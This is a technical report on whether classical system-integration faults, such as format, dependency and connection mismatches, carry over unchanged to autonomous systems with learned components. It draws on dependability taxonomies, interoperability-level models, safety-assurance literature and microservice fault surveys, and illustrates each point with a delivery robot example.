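# Do classical integration faults carry over unchanged to autonomous systems?

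## What is an integration fault, and what are the levels of abstraction?

System integration is the stage when engineers connect separately built parts and make them work as one system. For example, a car maker might connect one supplier's radar to another supplier's brakes, or a hospital might connect a laboratory's database to its own patient records. An integration fault is a fault in how such parts fit together. It can exist even when each part meets its own specification, so testing each part separately tends to miss it.

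Engineers have long known some integration faults, such as two programs exchanging dates in different formats, or a program calling a library function that the library's newest version no longer contains. Autonomous systems, such as driverless cars and delivery robots, are also assembled from separately built parts, with the same kinds of cables, message formats and software libraries. But they choose their own actions, sometimes in situations their designers did not anticipate, and many contain parts whose behaviour comes from training data. How much of the older experience still applies to them depends partly on what counts as a fault and how one classifies faults.

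### Faults, errors and failures

The usual vocabulary comes from work that a joint committee of computing specialists began in 1980. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the 2004 version, which distinguishes failures, errors and faults. It defines a system as a set of interacting components, each of which is itself a system, down to the level where there is no need to look further inside. The system delivers a service to a user, who may be a person or another system. A failure is the event in which the delivered service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

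An imaginary delivery robot carries parcels along city pavements. Its pedestrian detector turns camera images into a list of objects, with the position and speed of each, and sends the list to a route planner, which picks the robot's path. The detector's developers add a sixth field to every entry, but the planner accepts only entries with five fields and discards all others. This mismatch is the fault. It lies dormant until the detector sends its first list in the new form. The planner then works from a map with no people on it, which is the error. If the robot drives into someone, that is the failure. The wrong map does no harm on an empty pavement, and Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach the outside of a system.

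They also explain that a component's failure is a fault in the system that contains it. For example, a detector's crash is a failure to its developers and a fault to the engineer who assembles the robot. The six-field list is different because the fault lies in the combination of detector and planner. Neither component has failed, since the detector sends what its new documentation describes and the planner accepts what its own documentation describes.

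In the same taxonomy, Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's intended purpose, not its written specification. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable to its users, in which case the specification itself contained the fault. They accept that failures can therefore be "subjective and disputable" and may need human judgment to identify. Such disputes are usually short for a payroll program, but they last longer when nobody can write down in full what the system should do.

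Other definitions exist. *The AADL Error Library* (Procter and Feiler, 2018), a catalogue of error types for a language used to model system architectures, defines an error as the difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one, a definition that comes from an IEEE standard. More importantly, it sorts errors by effect rather than cause. Procter and Feiler argue that sorting by cause can put the same fault into different classes in different systems, and that the possible causes are practically endless, whereas an analyst can list the observable effects in advance. This makes sense for an engineer building a planner to survive bad input, because the planner has to handle a late message whatever delayed it. But finding out whether classical faults recur in autonomous systems requires knowing their causes, which means accepting some ambiguity in the classification.

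### Autonomous systems and learned components

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes autonomous systems as able to take decisions free from direct human control. That description alone would also cover many ordinary machines. AAIP's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from a research programme at the University of York, gives the example of a kettle that switches itself off when the water boils. The kettle makes a decision of sorts, but the glossary would call it automatic. It reserves "autonomous" for machines that work in an open environment, choose from a very large range of options, and face considerable uncertainty about the situation or the right response to it.

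Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British government's defence laboratory, distinguishes autonomous systems from highly automated ones in nearly the same way, by their ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or foresaw. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, add two features directly relevant to integration: the newer autonomous systems work in contexts that are complex, changing or only partly observable, and they pursue objectives that people can define only partially or implicitly. London's Docklands Light Railway has long run without human control, but behind physical barriers and under a signalling system, so its designers could state most of the context in advance, which the designers of a pavement robot cannot do. Whoever joins two parts relies on some description of what the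 whole system should do and where it should do it, and for the robot that description is incomplete before integration starts.

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, not from an explicit specification. To train the pedestrian detector, for example, its developers show it labelled images and adjust it until its answers match the labels well enough. Dstl describes training data as a partial expression of the requirements, since a picture labelled "cat" specifies that similar pictures should also be classified as cats. Learning and autonomy often come together, but neither requires the other. A spam filter learns but isn't part of an autonomous system. McDermid and colleagues break the work of an autonomous system into a cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting, and conventional code, learned components or a mixture can do any of the main stages.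 In the delivery robot, the detector handles understanding and the planner, which may well be conventional code, handles deciding.

For both classical and autonomous systems, assurance means confidence, justified by argument and evidence, that the system has a property such as safety. Assuring each part separately does not assure the whole system.

### How correct parts make an incorrect whole

*Understanding Integration Testing* (Pretschner and Gregor, 2023) formally describes what goes wrong when correct parts are combined. It treats every document in a project, from the first requirement to the finished code, as a description of behaviour that defines a set of permitted outputs for each input. A loose specification permits many outputs for the same input, while code normally produces one. A description Q refines a description P, written Q ⇒ P ("Q implies P"), if P permits everything that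 Q permits.

Let S be the specification of a system. Its designers split S into two part specifications, S1 and S2, with a connection between the parts. Two teams then write implementations, I1 and I2. In an ideal world three conditions hold:

1. S1 ∧ S2 ⇒ S. Any two parts that meet their own specifications will together do what the system should do.
2. I1 ⇒ S1 and I2 ⇒ S2. Each team has built its part correctly.
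3. The real connection between I1 and I2 behaves like the connection in the design.

If all three conditions hold, the assembled system satisfies S and nobody needs to test the integration. Tests on individual parts check only the second condition. If those tests pass and the assembled system still violates S, then either the first or the third condition does not hold.

When the third breaks down, Pretschner and Gregor speak of an interaction fault. On paper the connection is a perfect logical "and"; in the machine it is a function call, a cable, a radio link or a layer of messaging software, any of which can delay, reorder or lose what it carries. The design was sound, both parts are correct, and the messages do not arrive. The format, encoding and content of a message do not belong to the connection in this account, since the parts at either end are responsible for those. (Avižienis and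 colleagues use "interaction fault" for something else, namely any fault that reaches a system from outside during use, including operator mistakes and cosmic rays. The term has Pretschner and Gregor's meaning from here on.)

If the first condition fails, S1 and S2 together do not imply S, and the system has a design fault. This usually happens because the designers left something open. Pretschner and Gregor's example involves XML and JSON, two common text formats for structured data. Neither S1 nor S2 fixes the format, so one team writes a component that uses XML and the other writes one that uses JSON. Both components comply fully with their specifications, but they cannot communicate. A programmer can patch either component to get the system running, but neither is to blame, and the root cause stays in the design until both specifications are refined to name the same format.

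In their second example, both specifications fix the rate at which the parts communicate. S1 requires 100 messages a second (100 Hz), and S2 requires 33. Refinement cannot resolve the conflict, because it only narrows what a specification permits, and these two permit no common rate. Somebody has to modify a specification and so withdraw a commitment. This presumably takes more work than refinement, since other people may already have built on the commitment. A third case falls between these two, with one side fixed and the other open. A team reuses an existing component that computes with 32-bit numbers, but the new component's specification didn't mention number length, so its developers chose 64. Refining the new specification to require 32-bit numbers is then enough.

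Contradictory specifications logically imply everything, including S, so by the notation alone the 100 Hz and 33 Hz case counts as a success. To exclude it, the account needs an unstated condition that some real pair of parts can satisfy S1 and S2 at the same time. This omission matters little, because Pretschner and Gregor use the formulas to clarify concepts, not to calculate, and the difference between an open choice and a contradiction does not depend on them.

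The ideal case also makes an assumption that matters more in practice, which is that the formula includes a specification for every piece of supporting infrastructure, such as libraries, middleware and virtual machines. Few projects write these specifications. Projects also don't usually specify the particular group of parts a tester is joining, so the tester checks them against a hypothetical specification that exists only in the tests. Pretschner and Gregor propose to fill the gap with negative specifications, which are checklists of known integration faults that should be absent, such as unit or format mismatches. This is practical, but if autonomous systems have kinds of integration fault that nobody has catalogued, a checklist from conventional projects will miss them.

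Safety engineers describe the same gap without formulas. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy warns in *2.2.3 Controlling interactions between components* that individual components may meet their requirements while their interactions still produce unsafe behaviour. Its companion entry, *3.1.7 Interaction deviations*, lists inconsistent assumptions as one source. Both entries have only "To be determined" where they should give methods.

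### Six levels on which parts must match

Pretschner and Gregor distinguish a bad connection from a bad design, but nearly every interesting fault falls into the second group. Faults can be divided more finely by what the two parts failed to share. Six levels are enough here, and at each one a fault could occur between the robot's detector and its planner while both pass their own tests.

At the connection level, the parts need a channel that carries data between them. The robot's internal network carries both the detector's lists and raw video. When video traffic is heavy, the network drops some of the lists, which is an interaction fault in the strict sense.

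Syntax covers the format, data types, field count, and message structure of what the parts exchange. The sixth field that makes the planner discard the list is a syntactic fault.

A dependency is anything that a part needs in order to run, such as a library, a version, a service, a data stream or a resource, and a dependency fault means that it is missing, wrong or late. Suppose a routine update replaces the detector's graphics library with a version that does not support the robot's processor. The detector falls back on slower code and delivers three lists a second, but the planner needs ten. The 100 Hz and 33 Hz contradiction also belongs at this level, since one part needs a data stream at a rate the other will not supply. Sorting by cause is ambiguous here because a planner short of lists looks the same from outside whether the network dropped them or the detector never produced them.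 Procter and Feiler would classify both under the same effect.

The next level is meaning. In a semantic fault, the list arrives on time and in the right form, but its numbers stand for different things at the two ends. For example, the detector gives distances from the robot's centre, but the planner treats them as distances from the front bumper, which is 40 centimetres further forward. A pedestrian 50 centimetres from the centre is 10 centimetres from the bumper, but the planner calculates with 50. No format check can catch this, because every number is valid. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to the same kind of fault, a confusion of units.

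At the level of context, the parts interpret the data in the same way, but one of them is working in conditions it was not built or trained for. The detector's developers trained it on daylight images, and its specification covers daylight, but the planner's specification covers deliveries until ten at night. Each part meets its specification, yet the robot cannot reliably see anyone on a December evening. In Pretschner and Gregor's terms, S1 and S2 do not imply S, because S requires the robot to avoid people throughout its working hours. Engineers find this harder to check than a file format. Dstl treats an input that does not match the training data as a failure that the surrounding system should tolerate, and acknowledges that deciding what counts as a match is not always easy. Contextual faults also border on functional insufficiency, a hazard that arises when nothing is broken but the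 intended function is not good enough for the situation.

Purpose faults can remain even when all of this is in order. Suppose the detector's developers tuned it to report every shape that might be a person, to avoid missing anyone, and the planner's developers made it stop for any person within two metres. In a crowded shopping street, in daylight, the robot stops and never delivers its parcel. Both design decisions were defensible, but the combined behaviour does not serve the system's goal. Stopping is not always safe either, as Dstl notes with the example of a vehicle halted on a level crossing.

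In this report, connection, syntax and dependency are the lower levels, and context and purpose are the higher ones. Whether meaning belongs with the lower or higher levels is disputed. Engineers have long dealt with unit errors, which supports placing it low, but no one can determine from a data sheet what a learned detector classifies as a "pedestrian".

### The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model

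The best-known ladder of levels for this purpose comes from work on joining separately written simulations, mostly for military training. *The Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model* (Tolk and Muguira, 2003) presented the first version, and *Applying the Levels of Conceptual Interoperability Model* (Tolk, Diallo and Turnitsa) describes a later one with seven levels, from 0 (no interoperability) to 6. At level 1, the technical level, systems can exchange bits. At level 2 they share a data format, and at level 3 they share the meaning of the data. At level 4, the pragmatic level, each system has information about how the other will use the data. Level 5, the dynamic level, extends this to how each system's state and assumptions change over time. At level 6, the conceptual models behind the systems are aligned, including all their assumptions and constraints.

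| Level used here | What the parts must share | Nearest level of the interoperability model |
|---|---|---|
| Connection | A channel that carries the data | 1, technical |
| Syntax | Format, data types, field count, message structure | 2, syntactic |
| Dependency | The libraries, versions, services, streams and resources that each part needs | None |
| Meaning | What the data stand for, such as units and reference points | 3, semantic |
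| Context | The conditions in which each part works as intended | 4, pragmatic, with parts of 5 and 6 |
| Purpose | The goal that the combined behaviour should serve | None exactly |

The levels match closely at the bottom and less closely higher up. The interoperability model describes exchanges of information, so it does not cover a missing library. Its notion of context is also narrower, at least at level 4, where context means the receiver's use of the data and not the weather or the light. The conditions that a part presupposes appear only at levels 5 and 6, among the assumptions and constraints. *Achieving System-of-Systems Interoperability Levels Using Linked Data and Ontologies* (Axelsson, 2020) applies the model to autonomous vehicles and places information about each vehicle's mission at level 5. Its example is a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely under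 automatic control. If the leader brakes hard to avoid an obstacle, the followers must brake too, but a heavily loaded vehicle takes longer to stop, so the braking may cause a collision within the platoon. Vehicles that exchange data on their braking ability can choose a gentler response. Such an exchange helps prevent purpose faults but does not rule them out, since a vehicle can have full information about its neighbour's objective and still get in its way.

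Tolk (2018) argued that the main challenge in integrating simulations is making the models inside them composable, rather than software or computer engineering. This supports the suspicion that the higher levels are the troublesome ones. However, the evidence comes from simulations, which are made entirely of models and already had mature message standards, whereas a robot also has cables, sensors and a battery.

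The order of the six levels is only a working order. A missing library is not clearly more abstract than a malformed message, and dependency could as well come before syntax. Some faults belong to two levels. A 64-bit number sent to a 32-bit component is a data type mismatch, and therefore syntactic, but the damage occurs because the receiver reads it as a different number. The interoperability model has the same weakness. Its originators revised it several times, and Axelsson, who finds it very useful, complains that its lack of formal rigour sometimes makes it hard to interpret. The order does reflect that a fault at a later level can persist even when the earlier levels have no faults.

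### Levels and tiers

"Level" also has a second common meaning in systems engineering. In the sense above, a level measures how much two parts must share. In the second sense, it is a position in a hierarchy of size. Dstl's guide describes such a hierarchy, which runs from data and computing hardware through the algorithm, its integration and the complete system to the system of systems, in which several independent systems work together or at least share a space. Hawkins and colleagues call the steps of this hierarchy tiers and leave their number open. Using "tier" for the second sense helps avoid confusing the two.

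The two scales can vary independently. If one company's robots send XML to another company's traffic service, which reads only JSON, the fault is syntactic even though it occurs at the system-of-systems tier. The over-cautious detector and the over-cautious planner produce a purpose fault even though both programs run on one small computer. Avižienis and colleagues define every component as itself a system, so all six levels recur at each tier.

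People confuse the scales because some high-level faults become visible only at a high tier. Pretschner and Gregor give the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to that of the car in front. Many such controllers on the market amplify small changes of speed. When one car slows a little, the next slows more, and a traffic jam forms some way back for no apparent reason. Testing a single car cannot reveal this, because it is a property of the line of traffic. Similarly, a minimum distance between drones can be observed only when there are at least two drones.

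Pretschner and Gregor deny that such cases are integration faults and regard them as faults in the requirements or design of the larger system, here traffic management, which its builders overlooked when they specified the controller. Under the wider definition used here, the cruise controllers have an integration fault, a purpose fault at the traffic tier, because each can meet its own specification while the combination defeats the goal. The disagreement is partly about words, but under the narrow definition the level of purpose is almost empty, so the claim that integration risk concentrates there would be false from the outset.

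The wider definition also does not settle who should make the repair. For cruise control the answer was fairly simple, because engineers can correct the control algorithm once they know about the jams. When independently owned systems work well alone but cause a problem together, Dstl asks whose fault it is and which system should change, and concedes that there are no good answers yet. Five years later, Hawkins and colleagues still limit their guidance to single autonomous systems and leave the added risks of collaboration between systems to others.

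## What does it mean to say that lower-level faults carry over unchanged?

A missing library in a delivery robot may be the same sort of fault as a missing library in a payroll program and still be harder to find, or do more damage. Someone who says that lower-level faults carry over unchanged could therefore be making any of at least five claims about connection, syntax and dependency faults in autonomous systems:

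- Kind: the faults are of the same types as in conventional systems.
- Causes: they arise in the same ways.
- Frequency: they are as common.
- Detection: the same methods catch them.
- Harm: their consequences are as serious.

The claim about kind has to hold at least roughly before the other claims make sense. Comparing the frequency of dependency faults in two systems, for example, requires a category that fits both. Beyond that, almost any combination of the claims is possible.

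An incompatible graphics library can slow down the robot's pedestrian detector. Desktop programs have long had this fault for the same reason, and an ordinary compatibility check would catch it in either place. But a slow detector may let the robot drive into someone, while a slow video player only annoys the person watching. This fault therefore carries over unchanged in kind, causes and detection, but not in harm. A single example can't show whether such faults are equally frequent in both kinds of system.

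### Evidence for and against each claim

One can test the claim about kind by sorting faults from autonomous systems into a taxonomy of conventional faults. *A Taxonomy of Integration-Relevant Faults for Microservice Testing* (Gregor, Hentschel and colleagues, 2025) is a recent candidate, which covers software made up of many small services. If nearly every lower-level fault from a robot has an obvious place in the taxonomy, that supports the claim, and a group of faults with no place counts against it. The categories have to be narrow, such as "missing field" or "wrong number length", because a category as wide as "syntactic fault" covers every mismatch of form by definition, which would make the claim impossible to disprove.

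Some researchers extend an old taxonomy instead of testing it. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems* takes classifications of the ways a system can fail to deliver its required functions and extends them to systems with embedded AI. Such an extension is only weak evidence about whether the old faults carry over unchanged. It implies that the old list was incomplete for the new systems, but the old entries may still apply as before.

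Causes are harder to establish, because investigators need the history of a fault as well as its description, and a familiar mismatch might have a new cause. Dstl notes that developers often train a model on different hardware from what runs it in the field, and that the field hardware may store numbers less precisely to save memory. If the loss of precision made the robot's detector miss people, the fault would resemble the conventional mismatch between 32-bit and 64-bit components. But the conventional fault arose because a specification didn't mention number length, whereas engineers shortened the detector's numbers on purpose. The claim would be weaker if a large share of lower-level faults traced back to training or to the transfer of a trained model, and stronger if undocumented changes, unstated assumptions and neglected updates explained most of the faults in both kinds of system.

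The frequency of lower-level faults depends on what they are counted against. If a conventional warehouse program has 100 integration faults, 60 of them at the lower levels, and its autonomous successor has 200, again with 60 at the lower levels, the number of lower-level faults is unchanged but their share has halved, from 60% to 30%. If the successor also has three times as many interfaces, the rate of lower-level faults per interface has fallen by two thirds. Readers of a study that reports only shares can't tell whether old faults declined or new ones increased. Bug databases also contain only the faults that somebody noticed and reported, so autonomous systems will seem to have fewer faults if testers find fewer of them.

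The best evidence on detection would come from planting identical faults in a conventional system and an autonomous one, running the same tests on both, and comparing how many faults the tests catch. One reason to expect a difference is that a learned component may process bad input without raising an error. For example, a changed camera driver might send each pixel's colours in the order blue, green, red instead of red, green, blue. A person watching the video would notice blue faces within seconds. An object detector would still produce a list of objects, perhaps slightly less accurate, and a check on the image's size and type would pass.

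The same methods might also work but take more effort. According to Dstl, tests of an AI algorithm mostly give confidence in one specific combination of algorithm, data and hardware, so engineers have to test again whenever any of these changes. Whether the faults carry over "unchanged" then depends on whether the claim includes the effort needed to detect them or only that the same methods can detect them.

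To assess harm, one would compare the consequences of the same fault in both settings. McDermid and colleagues describe a case where they probably differ. Loss of communication and loss of propulsion are conventional vehicle failures, but they may be harder to handle when no human is present. Autonomy can also reduce harm, since a delivery robot has no driver to injure and its designers may have prepared for failed inputs. Dstl suggests that the integration can sometimes supply a replacement input just long enough for the system to stop safely. Accident reports are useful but biased, because they omit the many faults that did no harm. Planting faults deliberately, perhaps in simulation, avoids this bias.

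### The claims about new faults and risk

People often add to these five claims that the faults peculiar to autonomous systems lie at the higher levels, and that most of the risk does too. Neither follows from continuity at the lower levels. Robots could inherit every old format mismatch unchanged and also have new lower-level faults, such as mismatches between file formats that exist only for trained models. Supporting the first claim would require a collection of faults without conventional counterparts, nearly all of them concerning context or purpose.

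The result of such a study also depends on whether researchers class meaning, the disputed border between lower and higher levels, as a lower or a higher level. Suppose they find that detectors and planners often use different definitions of a pedestrian, and that conventional systems have nothing comparable. This is evidence against the claim about kind if meaning is a lower level, but evidence for the claim about new faults if it is a higher one. Researchers who choose after seeing the data can make the finding support either conclusion, so a fair test has to classify meaning in advance or report it separately.

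Even a perfect count of faults is not enough to test the claim about risk. Dstl defines risk as the likelihood of failure combined with its consequences, and adds that exposure grows with the number of systems and the time they operate. A rare purpose fault in a fleet of thousands may matter more or less than a common format fault that stops one robot in its depot, depending on figures that a fault taxonomy does not contain.

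### A taxonomy for choosing mitigations

The research closest to the subject is *Assuring the Integration of Autonomy* by Allsopp, Calford and colleagues (2021). They observed that engineers had little guidance on integrating new AI-based components into existing systems or with other AI components. To understand this need better, they created a taxonomy of integration faults for these components in autonomous systems. The taxonomy is meant to guide users towards suitable mitigations for each category of fault. They present it as a working version, with further work to come.

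This purpose affects what "the same kind" means. For an engineer choosing a mitigation, two faults are the same kind if the same remedy works for both. Suppose a familiar format mismatch needs a new remedy when the receiver is a trained model, because the model does not reject the malformed input. A taxonomy organised by remedy then has a reason to give the mismatch its own category, while one organised by form would leave it among the old syntactic faults. Two researchers could therefore disagree about whether the fault is new without disagreeing about any fact. In a taxonomy organised by remedy, the claims about kind and detection also nearly merge, since a fault that the old methods no longer handle becomes a different kind of fault.

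The two situations that Allsopp and colleagues name may also need different answers. When engineers add a learned component to an existing system, one side of the interface usually has a conventional specification to test against. When they connect two learned components, possibly neither side does. Experience with conventional systems could therefore carry over well in one case and badly in the other.

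### Does autonomy supplement or disrupt safety engineering?

Safety engineers debate the broader question of whether their established methods still work for autonomous systems. People sometimes equate this with the question of whether the old faults persist, so we should check what the main positions imply for each of the five claims.

McDermid and colleagues hold that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", but that engineers must supplement those processes, especially where machine learning handles perception or decisions. Engineers still need to look for single points of failure, for example. Under the guidance they describe, which Hawkins and colleagues revised in July 2026, engineers develop ordinary parts by conventional processes and learned parts by a separate method. To manage hazardous failures, they may use classical failure mode and effects analysis, which lists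 the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences, but they also have to consider misclassified and undetected objects. This supports the claim about detection for the robot's cables, message formats and ordinary libraries, but not for the whole robot. The remark about absent humans counts against the claim about harm.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe AI systems as both an evolution and a step change. Such systems often automate existing procedures but work differently, and some do entirely new things and so create new hazards. Conventional assurance requires a nearly complete understanding of critical components. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for most AI components, whose developers arrive at their behaviour by experiment.

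They also explain why more testing cannot replace understanding. If a system has run for *n* hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is only about even. The target for catastrophic failures in commercial aircraft is no more than about one in a billion hours, and showing that by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Aircraft makers need far less testing because conventional assurance already gives them reason to believe that the system contains no dangerous faults. With 95% confidence in that, *n* hours without failure make about 10*n* more hours likely. This tenfold gain may not apply to systems with learned components. It might still apply to the robot's message parser, if its developers assured the parser conventionally, but a long trial without failures would then be better evidence about the parser than about the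 robot.

*Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) reports on a seminar held in April 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German meeting centre for computer scientists. Troubitsyna and colleagues write that people widely accept that AI is disruptive for safety engineering methods and practices. But they later write that using AI for individual components should "in some respects" not radically change systems safety engineering, because safety is a property of the whole system. The report summarises separate group discussions without attributing opinions to individuals, so the two views may come from different groups.

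The seminar's more specific argument is about fault models, which are tested theories of how something goes wrong and therefore of what to control and check. Engineers have fault models for conventional hardware and software but not for learned models, so Troubitsyna and colleagues would limit learned models to functions whose failure people can accept, and use these low-criticality applications to gain experience. They also want engineers to apply existing processes more rigorously and add new methods, such as ones for tracing a requirement to the training data. This last recommendation is hard to distinguish from McDermid and colleagues' supplements.

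In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) start from the gaps that engineers must close before autonomous AI-based systems reach integrity comparable to that of conventional safety-critical systems. They identify extensions to conventional assurance that, combined in one framework, "may go some way" to reducing these gaps. They therefore keep conventional assurance as a base but do not promise that extending it will be sufficient.

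| Position | Kind | Causes | Frequency | Detection | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDermid and colleagues | Affirm by implication, for conventional failures | Leave alone | Leave alone | Affirm for conventional parts, deny for learned parts | Deny for some failures when no human is present |
| Bloomfield and Rushby | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Affirm for conventional parts, deny for most learned parts | Leave alone |
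| Troubitsyna and colleagues | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Affirm in part for whole systems, deny for learned parts | Leave alone |
| Burton and colleagues | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone | Deny that conventional methods are enough for the whole system | Leave alone |

The debate is almost entirely about detection, and more about learned components than about the connections between parts. None of the four positions compares the causes or the frequency of lower-level faults. It would therefore be a mistake to cite McDermid and colleagues as evidence that old integration faults persist unchanged, since a method can remain useful while the faults change. It would also be a mistake to cite the Dagstuhl seminar as evidence that they don't, since new faults can make a method inadequate even if the old ones stay the same.

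"Supplement" and "disrupt" also exaggerate the disagreement, which is over whether engineers can assure a learned component itself. McDermid and colleagues think engineers can build a safety case for one from evidence about its requirements, training data, performance on separate test data and behaviour on the final hardware. They report applying this approach to wildfire detection from satellites and emergency braking for pedestrians, but concede that it does not specify how much evidence is enough. Bloomfield and Rushby set a higher standard and prefer to have conventional guards check the learned component's behaviour. Such a guard can keep a drone inside permitted airspace using ordinary navigation equipment, but a guard for a self-driving car must locate other road users, which usually requires machine learning. They therefore accept that conventional guards are not always available.

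Guards could also affect how often lower-level faults occur. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that the checks and the responses to them add complexity and may introduce failures of their own. Each guard has to receive data from other parts and send commands to them, and each of these links can fail through a late message or a mismatched format. An autonomous system could therefore have more of the old faults than its predecessor because its engineers added guards against the new ones.

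## Which integration faults does conventional engineering already understand?

Conventional engineers have listed integration faults for decades, mostly so that testers know what to look for. *Integration and Component-based Software Testing*, a set of lecture slides by Anderson, Pezzè and Young, gives a short list of typical faults. Two modules may interpret a value differently, for instance one in metres and the other in yards. A value may be too big for the space the receiver has set aside. Two modules may write to the same temporary file, which neither specification mentions. The list also includes misunderstood functions, unexpected slowness, and calls that turn out to be incompatible only when the program runs. Confusing metres with yards is a semantic fault, so even this introductory list covers more than formats and libraries.

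### The established taxonomies

Mariani (2003), in *A fault taxonomy for component-based software*, proposed a classification of faults in systems built from reusable components. Developers already had many models and tools for designing such systems but too little support for analysing and testing them, and Mariani wanted the taxonomy to help people develop and evaluate test techniques. Anderson and colleagues point out that reusable components are hard to test because their producers cannot foresee every use and their users usually cannot see inside them.

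The AADL Error Library, which Procter and Feiler describe, sorts errors by effect into four families. Service errors concern the number of messages, such as when one never arrives. Value errors concern the content of messages, and timing errors concern when they are delivered. Replication errors affect messages sent to several receivers, where the copies may all be wrong or may differ from one another. The definitions are partly formal. Each message *i* has a value *v* and a delivery time *δ*, and the specification gives a set of correct values *V* and a permitted range of times *D*. A value error occurs when *v* is not in *V*, and a delivery is late when *δ* falls after *D*.

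Procter and Feiler also divide value errors by whether the receiving system can detect them. It can detect a percentage above 100, which is out of range, or text in place of a whole number, which the expected type cannot represent. Other wrong values look ordinary, and only an observer who already knew the right value would notice them. Syntactic faults tend to produce detectable errors and semantic faults undetectable ones, although a confusion of units can sometimes produce a number that fails a range check. Comparing copies of the same information can also expose an error that no single receiver could detect. In one military avionics project, engineers using the library discovered that information about the aircraft's location travelled along two paths, one of which took much longer to compute.

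Gregor and colleagues wrote their taxonomy for microservices, which run separately and exchange messages over a network. They adapted the main categories of a 2007 classification for an older style of service-based software, then interviewed ten practitioners with experience from more than 20 projects. Two researchers independently sorted the reported faults into the existing categories, created new ones where nothing fitted, and resolved disagreements by discussion. The team dropped old categories that no interviewee's experience supported. The final taxonomy has six main categories (description, deployment, discovery, composition, connection and execution) and 61 lower ones. In a survey of 16 other practitioners about 23 of the broader categories, at least half had encountered 21 of them.

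The table gives some of the survey's results, as percentages of all 16 respondents.

| Fault category | Nearest level | Have met it | Call it highly severe | Call the repair effort high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection disrupted | Connection | 69% | 50% | 31% |
| Format fault in a service's description | Syntax | 75% | 13% | 0% |
| Required resource missing | Dependency | 94% | 56% | 6% |
| Wrong configuration | Mostly dependency | 100% | 75% | 31% |
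| Service and environment incompatible | Dependency | 56% | 50% | 38% |
| Content fault in a service's description | Mostly meaning | 88% | 19% | 25% |
| Incompatible components | Syntax or meaning | 94% | 31% | 44% |

Format faults in descriptions seem to be more a nuisance than a danger, since nobody found them hard to repair. Missing resources are also fairly easy to repair, but more than half of the respondents considered them highly severe, so an old and simple fault can still do a lot of damage. The survey is less informative about the balance between syntax and meaning, because "incompatible components" covers both mismatched formats and mismatched meanings, such as a sender that means dollars when the receiver assumes euros. It also measures how many people have ever met a fault, not how often it occurs. Half of the respondents had at least seven years of experience with microservices,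 so a fault could reach a high percentage even if each person had met it only once.

Many of the categories were new to the literature on microservices. An earlier taxonomy by Silva and colleagues did not cover discovery, the process by which one service finds another, or faulty service descriptions, for which Gregor and colleagues have eight detailed types. Silva and colleagues had organised their taxonomy around qualities such as maintainability and security, so they were looking for different things. Most engineers had already met these faults at work, so a fault that is missing from published taxonomies is not necessarily new.

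Even a recent taxonomy of integration faults can have gaps. In *Benchmarking Component and Integration Testing in Microservices*, Gregor, Skalski and Pretschner tested TrainTicket, a railway booking system of 41 services that researchers use as a benchmark. They found 51 faults of 27 types and compared the types with three taxonomies, including the one for integration faults. They proposed 11 new categories, ten for the two broader taxonomies and one, "unauthorized access granted", for the integration taxonomy. In one fault of this kind, anyone could reach a web address reserved for administrators by adding an extra slash to the end.

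### How syntactic faults arise and what catches them

A syntactic fault occurs when two programs use different rules for the format of the data they exchange. For example, a hospital laboratory's program might send each blood test result to the patient records program as a row of text, with the patient number, test, value and date in a fixed order. Each program has its own copy of the rule for that format, and a fault occurs when the copies differ. Often the teams never fully agreed on the rule, or one team changed its copy without telling the other. Gregor and colleagues interviewed practitioners who mentioned ambiguous descriptions that led to incompatible interfaces. Some had also moved shared functions into common libraries and later could not tell which services a change to a library would affect.

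If the records program rejects the malformed row, somebody will probably notice soon, but the trouble lasts longer if the program accepts it. For example, when the laboratory writes the day before the month and the records program reads the month first, a check will catch the fault in 13/04 because there is no thirteenth month, but the program will accept 03/04, meaning 3 April, as 4 March.

Type checking is one of several methods that guard against such mismatches. In a strictly typed language, a compiler checks before the program runs that every function receives the kinds of value it declares, such as a number rather than a piece of text. The check covers every call in the compiled code, including calls that no tester thought of, but it does not cover data from a separately compiled program, whose developers may have declared different types.

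The receiver at that boundary checks each incoming message against a schema, which is a machine-readable description of the permitted messages, including their fields, types and sometimes ranges. Every message that passes has the described form, but the laboratory may still have sent the wrong patient's result, or the two sides may hold different versions of the schema.

An interface control document is a written agreement between teams about what crosses an interface. It can include much that a schema leaves out, such as units, timing and the procedure for making changes. Anderson and colleagues define a component's interface just as broadly, as everything a user must know about the component, including its performance, capacity and dependencies on other components. But writing these details down doesn't guarantee them unless people follow the document and somebody checks that they have.

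Contract tests automate part of that checking. The team responsible for the patient records writes down sample requests and the answers its program relies on. Before each release, the laboratory's team runs these samples to check that the new version still gives those answers. The tests cannot check a need that nobody recorded. They may also pass when the two teams interpret the same sample differently, since both expect the answer "5.5".

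### How dependency faults arise and what catches them

Most programs depend on external libraries, settings, databases and other services. A program looks these up by name while it is being built, starting up or running, and uses whatever it finds. It may find nothing, the wrong version, or something that responds too late. Libraries depend on other libraries, so two components that work separately may require incompatible versions of the same library.

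Unlike most syntactic faults, a dependency fault can appear in a system whose own code has not changed. Some practitioners interviewed by Gregor and colleagues had seen a cloud provider's update make the environment incompatible with a service that had worked there before. Others described databases that were missing when a service started, and incorrectly set access rights. A service may start normally despite such a fault and then fail when it first needs the missing resource.

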